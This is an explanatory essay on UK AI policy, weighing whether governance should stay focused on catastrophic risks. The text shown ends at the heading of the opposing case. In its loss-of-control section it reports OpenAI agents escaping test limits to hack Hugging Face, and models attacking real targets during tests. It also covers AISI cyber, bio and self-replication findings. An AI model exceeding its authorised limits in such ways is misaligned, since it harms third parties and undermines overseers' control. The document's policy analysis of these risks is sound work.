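# Should UK AI Governance Stay Focused on Risks to Life and Limb or Widen Its Scope?

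## How UK AI policy came to concentrate on severe risks

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It relies mainly on existing regulators and a specialist government body. Regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, for personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority, for financial services, apply their ordinary powers to AI in their own fields. Since 2023 the specialist body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and researched its possible dangers. AISI concentrates on the gravest ones: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, serious crime, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Other bodies mostly handle discrimination, job losses and privacy. Ministers, MPs and campaigners disagree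 about whether that division should continue, and whether a future AI law should cover only the gravest dangers or the others as well.

"Life-and-limb risks" is shorthand, not a legal term, for AI dangers that could kill or injure people, especially on a large scale. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the government's own wording in a letter to a Commons committee, which described AISI's focus as "serious AI risks with security implications" (Kyle, 2025). The two phrases overlap only partly, since a security risk need not threaten anyone's life. "Wider harms" is shorthand for social, economic and rights-based damage, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, unemployment, or having no way to challenge a machine's decision.

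"Scope" can also mean either the kinds of harm a law or public body has the job of preventing or the AI systems and companies the law covers. A law can be narrow in one sense and wide in the other. A ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent addresses one harm but applies to any tool that causes it, however small. A law on the builders of frontier models could cover perhaps half a dozen companies but require them to look for a wide range of harms, from weapons advice to biased hiring recommendations. Someone who asks for a "narrow" AI bill may mean either sense, so it is worth checking which.

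### From bias to extreme risks

Until at least 2021, British AI policy gave more attention to problems such as bias than to severe risks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a Commons committee in 2016 that worried about bias in AI systems and decided that further study should come before regulation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee examined algorithmic bias, data protection and the market power of a few technology companies. It also discussed superintelligent machines, but concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the same year. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but this did not immediately lead to policy. The National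 AI Strategy of 2021 still gave priority to bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs, though its final section proposed future work on catastrophic risks.

Meanwhile, people outside government were warning of much worse outcomes. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject that year. Legislators and officials had heard the argument, but they mostly thought it was about a distant future and that unfair treatment by existing systems was more urgent.

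The fullest statement of that outlook is a white paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament in March 2023. DSIT named damage to physical and mental health, invasion of privacy, breaches of human rights, bias and discrimination among the risks, and mentioned national security as well. It set five principles for anyone developing or using AI:

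- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust
- their workings should be as open and explainable as the situation calls for
- they should treat people fairly
- somebody should oversee them and answer for what they do
- people should be able to challenge a harmful outcome and have it put right

Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, but the principles had no statutory force. DSIT expected to ask Parliament later for a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them, but said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the system worked without one. It ruled out a new AI regulator. This approach is called context-based regulation because the rules apply to how a system is used rather than to the underlying technology. The minister's foreword gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives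 medical advice.

This was very wide on both dimensions of scope, covering nearly every harm and nearly every system. But it had no legal force and no power over developers, the companies that build the models. The second gap matters most for severe risks, because context-based regulation works through the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, such as a bank or a hospital. If a general-purpose model helps someone who wants to make a pathogen, there may be no deployer in a regulated field to hold responsible. Only the developer could prevent the model from giving that help.

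ChatGPT had come out a few months before the white paper and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, heightened concern that regulating AI only where it is used might not be enough. Rishi Sunak's government responded in 2023 by hosting the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI safety. It also founded the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. Unlike the European Union, the government did not regulate the development of frontier AI.

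The new institute's founding remit was broad. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, which covers the later renaming, reports that Sunak originally promised it would address risks ranging from bias, misinformation and other social harms to "the most extreme risks of all", such as loss of human control. So in 2023 the institute and the general framework both covered both kinds of harm. But the institute was created because of the extreme risks, and regulators already had some responsibility for the social harms.

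### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced the change of name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. People on both sides of the argument about scope rely on this short letter.

Kyle's examples of the institute's concerns were cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons developed with AI's help, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from, and set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Towards the end he discussed loss of control, though he didn't use the phrase. Citing the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, he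 said the government had to consider risks arising "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

The institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with those issues, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which he described as ensuring that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

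Kyle did not quite separate deadly risks from the others, since fraud and child sexual abuse both stayed in the institute's remit. Fraud takes people's money but seldom kills them. Child sexual abuse is a terrible crime against individuals, but it is a different kind of risk from an engineered pandemic. Police and security agencies deal with both crimes, as they do with bioweapons. The letter does not mention jobs, privacy or redress, so it neither adds them to the institute's remit nor removes them. Neither of the two schemes that were to handle bias can investigate a complaint or order a company to compensate anyone. Some existing regulators can, but Kyle did not mention them.

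It is less clear how much changed inside the institute. The Independent reported that Kyle insisted its work "won't change", and security and crime were already part of its remit, alongside the wider effects of AI on society. If he was right, the institute had already been doing little on bias, and the renaming changed what it publicly promised more than its daily work. That promise mattered to critics such as Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the communiqué of an AI summit in Paris. Britain said the communiqué lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and avoided harder questions of national safety.

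A minister could narrow AISI's remit by speech and letter because no Act of Parliament establishes the institute or sets its duties or powers. A later minister could widen the remit again in the same way.

### The promised law

Labour had come to power in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. This model-level regulation would have placed duties on the companies that build general-purpose models rather than on those who use them. The manifesto did not specify which harms the regulation would address, so a bill could have covered bioweapons alone or included discrimination and many other harms.

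No such bill has appeared. Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government had yet to act on its promise, and that was still true in late 2026. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The MPs pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a new model before release or learning of an incident afterwards. They identified ten gaps, including that there is no statutory power to demand access to a model, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. Most of the ten concern severe risks, but the list also includes liability and redress, and the MPs suggested a framework of digital rights alongside a duty on developers to prevent harm.

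Andy Burnham had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and had been in office for about four months at the start of December, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). He gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes how pressure for a bill grew through September. A researcher at the American developer Anthropic had resigned, accusing AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had reportedly attacked or tried to attack government computers in Australia, the United States and Canada.

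Narayan resisted the pressure for several reasons, some better than others. At the Labour conference he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model in the country. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a civil claim from the owner. The larger problem is that even if Narayan were right about the law, it would only stop people building dangerous models in Britain, and nearly all the models that worry his critics come from the United States and China.

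Narayan made a better case on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed inspectors, at first only four. He concluded that laws need institutions with the expertise to act on them. He added that no country can isolate itself, because companies release increasingly capable models openly and across borders. Both points are sound, but the history can also support the opposite conclusion, that expert institutions need laws to enforce. The 1833 inspectors were enforcing an Act of Parliament, and AISI has no statute, although it employs more than a hundred technical specialists.

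Narayan has not ruled out legislation. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) said that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in the October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that he has described his position as a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism". He also talks about harms other than severe risks. He told the Imperial College audience that he was proud of having banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. This fits a pattern in which ministers deal with each social harm through a separate measure and keep the specialist institute for security.

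### The cyber bill

The nearest thing to a legal duty on AI developers is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water and extends them to data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament also made on 12 October, Narayan said the government was considering how the bill's regime could guard against AI-related cyber and loss-of-control risks, for instance through near-miss reporting. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told developers more bluntly that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, though he had no power to order this.

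Ministers tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It reports that secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, would follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, interpreted it much more dramatically in her opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She argued that if an energy company or data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect the developer wherever it was based, require tests and impose sanctions. Even on her reading, the amendment gives ministers powers that they may not use, and any duties on developers would depend on later rules. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

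As of early December 2026, no government bill before Parliament is intended to regulate the companies that build frontier models. One bill might cover some of them indirectly, through its rules on cyber security and essential services, but it would not help someone whom a biased system had turned down for a job.

### The statement of 30 November 2026

Burnham set out the government's current position before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He spoke shortly after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had probably enabled, and a day after AISI had written to him about the pace of AI development. He told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript published in Byrne, *Today's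 AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also wrote to the committee the same day (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026).

His central demand was that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, turns this into four "guardrails" for international agreement. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers openly share what they know about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham told the committee that these experts would be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". The fourth is that the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of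 the reach of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these ideas as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, which ends with a summit in Manchester that November. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. At home, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

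None of the four guardrails mentions discrimination, privacy, job losses or redress, but their wording is not strictly limited to risks to life and limb. The G20 could read "the risks" in the second and third to include bias, and "a force for good, not harm" could cover almost anything. But everything around the guardrails, from the warning about AI that improves itself to the new spending, is about control and security, so the negotiators are unlikely to read them much more broadly.

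Burnham's ministers do not want to put even the narrow version into domestic law for now. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). This is in tension with the third guardrail, though a government can consistently want a rule for everybody and refuse to adopt it alone. Reynolds feared that a British law would cut the country off from the best American models. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He relied instead on the 2023 arrangement, in which AI is overseen sector by sector (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). Byrne replied that Parliament can still set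 the terms for AI sold in Britain.

There is a little evidence on access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Most of the EU's problem was therefore already present in the UK, which has no AI law. If regulation explains the remaining difference, which it may not, it has so far affected about four releases in a hundred. However, developers could react more strongly to a compulsory test than to the EU's rules.

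Reynolds objects to putting any duties on foreign developers. That objection concerns which AI systems a law should cover and has little to do with which harms it should address. It applies about as strongly to a short bill on bioweapons and loss of control as to the broad AI bill that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for in September.

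## The case for keeping the focus on threats to life and security

Supporters of the present focus argue that a small specialist body, and any law Parliament builds around it, should deal first with dangers that could kill many people or cripple essential services, because a country may not get a second chance to deal with them. They can hold this view without thinking that discrimination or job losses are trivial. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, drew this boundary when he opened a debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, on 10 December 2025. He said the debate was about AI that "could directly harm or kill people" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His examples were biological threats, cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons and systems beyond human control.

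The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more bureaucratic test. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, it favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes particularly serious, and that a government-backed research body is best placed to reduce. AISI can therefore accept that a harm is serious and still leave it to somebody else. Its list is a little wider than Mohamed's. Besides cyber misuse, crime, autonomous systems and "dual-use" science (research that can serve medicine or weapons), it includes the manipulation of people and the strain that widespread AI may put on the economy and society.

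### Deaths that nobody can reverse

If a biased system turns someone down for a job, they can complain, win damages and apply elsewhere, and a court or regulator can make the company fix the system. If the government handles this badly for five years, it does real damage but can still change course. Neither an appeal nor compensation could reverse the deaths from an engineered epidemic. Mohamed made the same point about loss of control, arguing that if Parliament does not regulate in time, it may never get the technology back under control.

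Safety rules usually improve after accidents, because investigators find out why an aircraft crashed and manufacturers change the next one. This only works if society can bear the first accident, so supporters of the focus want the government to act on pandemic-scale dangers before the evidence is complete.

Some wider harms are also irreversible, such as the death of someone who followed a chatbot's advice about an eating disorder. Catastrophic risks differ mostly in the number of people who could die at once.

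All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 100,000 people. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected harm of 100 deaths a year, which is the average over many imagined years. The table shows how the expected harm changes when only the probability changes.

| Invented chance in any one year | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one such event in 30 years |
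|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.03% |

Now suppose that another use of AI, also hypothetical, kills 50 people every year. The possible catastrophe would kill more people per year on average if its yearly chance is above 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 1,000, it would kill twice as many on average. Yet there is a 97% chance that it would not happen in 30 years, so a government that ignored it would probably look sensible for all that time.

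Where to direct effort depends on how much a harm can be reduced as well as on its size. A new law that cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth would save 10 expected lives a year, while a cheaper measure that halved the steady harm would save 25. The case for keeping the focus therefore also depends on whether governments can reduce the catastrophic risks by a useful amount.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows which row of the table is right. There is no series of past AI catastrophes to count, so the probabilities are personal judgements, and experts differ widely. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, believes there is a greater than 10% chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Mohamed quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts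 the existential threat above 50%. If Hubinger's figure means a 10% chance of extinction, it comes to about 1% a year, or roughly 80 million expected deaths a year worldwide. A figure that large would put AI risk ahead of every other policy priority, which is a good reason to be wary of letting one person's estimate decide a budget.

Averaging the guesses does not solve the problem. Someone who thinks 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely should expect about 50 deaths a year, nearly all of them from the higher guess. Adding a 1% chance that the true figure is 1 in 10 would add another 100. Ignorance is therefore no reason to treat the risk as zero, but the highest guess will tend to account for most of the expected deaths.

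The argument is better without a probability estimate. If a harm is irreversible and its probability is unknown, it makes sense to spend early on better information and to keep the ability to stop. Most of AISI's work is gathering that information, but keeping the ability to stop would require powers that it does not have.

### Dangers that start with the developer

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told MPs that the government was relying on AISI, a growing AI assurance industry and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Regulation at the point of use does little to stop a criminal from misusing a general-purpose chatbot, but the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious accounts or hold back a release.

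Developers can make a large difference to how well a model's safeguards work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. A bank or hospital that uses such a model has little influence over how well the safeguards work.

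Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it and nobody can recall the copies. The AI Security Institute reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, do about as well in cyber tests as closed models that came out 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. This supports the case for acting before release, but it also weakens the case for a British law on its own, because both models are Chinese. Even if British rules made every closed American model perfectly safe, open models with similar capabilities might be available about half a year later.

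Ordinary organisations can do a lot against hackers, with or without AI, so the claim that only developers can help is also too strong for cyber-attacks. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter that the two ministers sent to business leaders in April, told companies to install updates, keep backups and get the government's basic security certificate, the same measures as before AI. Organisations can do much less against a new pathogen or a model that escapes its developer's control.

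### Expertise inside the state

Judging whether an AI system's advice on a pathogen is dangerous requires biologists, secure facilities and some knowledge of what hostile groups can already do, which intelligence agencies keep secret. AISI works with those agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and it leaves the details of its dual-use science out of its published agenda. A university or charity can test a recruitment tool for bias with public data, but it could not easily test pathogen advice, and most people would not want it to try.

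AISI also has a track record, having studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and recruiting strong technical staff for less than companies pay. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. A minister told Parliament that developers give AISI early access because they respect it (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

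Respect for AISI may not be enough to secure its access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this access has been under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AISI's expertise is therefore a good reason to keep its specialists on severe risks, and perhaps a better reason to give them legal powers, but it is not a reason to stop Parliament from giving other bodies other duties. The fear that a wider remit would dilute AISI's own work is a separate argument.

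### A list short enough to test and agree on

A cyber test can have a clear answer, because the model either takes over the network or does not. Fairness is harder to test because it has competing definitions. An employer might want a screening tool to invite equal shares of men and women to interview, or to make mistakes equally often about both, but the tool often cannot do both. A regulator has to choose between these definitions, and the choice is partly political.

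Supporters of this focus also expect countries to agree more easily on a short list of threats. The blogger tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, points out that 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. Britain and the United States later rejected the broader Paris communiqué. After AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In September a group of heads of state issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, replied with an even narrower demand for pressure on companies to immediately limit the use of AI to improve itself (Brakel, *We must pressure AI companies*, 2026).

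This evidence is suggestive at best. The US administration changed between the Bletchley and Paris summits, which may explain the different outcomes better than the subject matter does. A country also commits to very little by signing a declaration that loss of control would be bad. A binding agreement would need a definition of loss of control and a way to test for it, and both are at least as hard to develop as they are for fairness.

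### What the cyber tests found

The danger of AI-enabled cyber-attacks has become hard to dismiss as speculative, though critics have long described threats to life and security that way. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. The testers began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve something hidden there. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

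Each puzzle tests one skill, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the technology that runs physical equipment.

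A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a score of 3 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 between versions is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The first success on Cooling Tower is more important, because damage to physical equipment is one of the more direct ways a cyber-attack could kill people.

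Mythos Preview started inside the network, with no one defending the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended organisation, but it found that the model could attack small, weakly defended ones without human help, and there are many of them.

The speed of change is also evidence for this focus. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, completed 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

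Only six of the test tasks behind these estimates take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good such a model is. The doubling time doesn't depend much on any single earlier model, since dropping one moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In their April letter, Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every 4 months, but AISI had measured the length of cyber tasks, not capability in general.

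*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI's directors repeated the trend to Burnham in November and added that the strongest models since February were improving even faster. By then, evidence had also come from outside the laboratory, including the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and November's jump in AI-assisted attacks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the NCSC has told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years. The count of reported attacks depends on victims noticing that AI was involved, so the true rise could be larger or smaller. These sources show a serious and growing threat to security, but none connects an AI-assisted cyber-attack with a death, so the threat to life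 is still an inference.

### Chemistry and biology

The argument about mass deaths applies best to biological weapons, but the public evidence on them is harder to interpret, partly because AISI deliberately withholds details. Its fullest public figures, from December 2025, cover models released up to that October, so they are now out of date.

People with PhDs scored 38% on AISI's biology questions. Models passed that score in 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% above the experts. AISI also asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and the internet and others using the internet alone. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

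Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this result as "almost five times more likely", which overstates it because the 4.7 figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group did, or 2.7 times as many. That would still be a big effect. However, the groups wrote instructions rather than producing a virus, and AISI tested only some of those instructions in a laboratory. The same models could not design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

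Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models of mid-2025. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures, but AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the hardest one, completing all the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. This is the best evidence against the alarming view of biological risk because the trial measured laboratory work rather than exam answers.

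The trial's result may not apply to newer models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of the reason novices failed, that part of the barrier is shrinking. Many people had attributed the failure to novices' lack of a practical feel for laboratory work that nobody can learn from text. Only a new trial with current models could show how much further novices would now get.

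The latest work in this field from the AI Security Institute (AISI), *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (26 October 2026), covers a different route to harm. Some scientists who build specialised AI tools for biology keep part of the method private, either to protect their business or to prevent misuse. AISI and SecureBio created a test of whether a coding agent can rebuild such a tool from the limited information published. AISI expects agents to get better at this. If they do, keeping a dangerous tool private will protect people less than its makers hope.

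Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned on 13 October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). He may well have seen evidence that the public has not, but outsiders cannot check his warning. AI models contain enough biological knowledge to worry experts, but nobody has publicly shown a novice using them to make a weapon.

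### Loss of control and AI that builds AI

In December 2025 AISI reported that the best models succeeded in 60% of its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. These tests measure the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate unless a tester had asked it to, so loss of control was still mainly a forecast at that point.

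After the events of 2026, the risk of AI agents acting outside their limits is no longer speculative. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the hack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reported in August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations during AISI's own tests. These were not rebellions, and people regained control each time, but nobody had authorised the models to attack those targets. The idea that such agents could get permanently out of control is still speculative.

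The AI Security Institute (AISI) is most worried that AI systems now help to build their successors. Its *Technical primer* of 30 November describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. On some projects they also propose ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more research, which can lead to even better AI. If this process needed no human at all, it would be recursive self-improvement. AISI fears that faster progress could outrun efforts to measure what models can do and to test safeguards. It also says that the pace is uncertain and that there are reasons it could slow down.

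*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave Burnham this warning on 29 November, and he responded with his call for international guardrails. The Straits Times quotes them as writing that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They saw significant limitations in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain". The warning is strong because it comes from the government's own testers, though they made clear that it is their judgement rather than something they measured.

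In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the idea is speculative and commercially convenient. He discusses a study that Anthropic commissioned from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the company made two years' progress with AI help and would have made about 1.2 years' without it. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the estimate, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

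Salvaggio is right that a company with shares to sell benefits from the belief that its product is about to improve itself, and that outsiders cannot check the best evidence. AISI has nothing to sell, though it too depends on the companies for much of what it knows. His scepticism is strongest against the idea that AI will improve itself with no people involved, but AISI's concern is justified by much less. If AI only doubles the speed of progress, a testing body that used to have six months to prepare for a new model will have three.

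### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest version of this approach is a bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced on 8 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that it would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Mohamed had defined superintelligence for MPs as AI that significantly exceeds the upper limit of human ability in every field. The bill addresses a very narrow range of harms and covers a kind of system that nobody has yet announced, but it goes further than anything the government has proposed because it forbids the activity instead of asking companies to manage the risk.

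Sobel's supporters argue that if people could not regain control of such a system, tests after it exists would come too late, so the law has to stop developers from building it. More than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to back the bill in a letter of 11 September, which the campaign group ControlAI published. The signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, once first minister of Northern Ireland. They also asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) had already argued that Britain, as the first country with an AI Security Institute, was uniquely placed to lead such talks.

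In a parallel effort in Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). An American law would matter far more than a British one because several of the leading developers are in the United States.

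The British government replied that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Kendall had given a fuller reason in April, when she rejected calls for a pause in AI development as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that a country that withdrew from AI would be at the mercy of those that did not (Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). That is a reasonable argument against Britain pausing alone, but a weaker one against this bill, which would leave ordinary AI work untouched. If Narayan is right that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain, the ban would do almost no harm or good at home, and its value would lie in the example it set.

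Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November. Bills of this kind very rarely pass without the government's support. This one would also need a legal threshold for a system that does not exist, and thresholds for catastrophe are hard to set even for existing systems.

The larger weakness of a ban on superintelligence is that it would miss most of the dangers for which there is evidence. Mythos Preview is not superintelligent, and neither were the agents that hacked Hugging Face. A terrorist would not need a superintelligent model for help with a pathogen. Anyone alarmed by the events of 2026 has reason to want rules for the models companies are already building, whether or not Parliament also bans superintelligent ones.

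## The case for widening the scope to social, economic and rights-based harms

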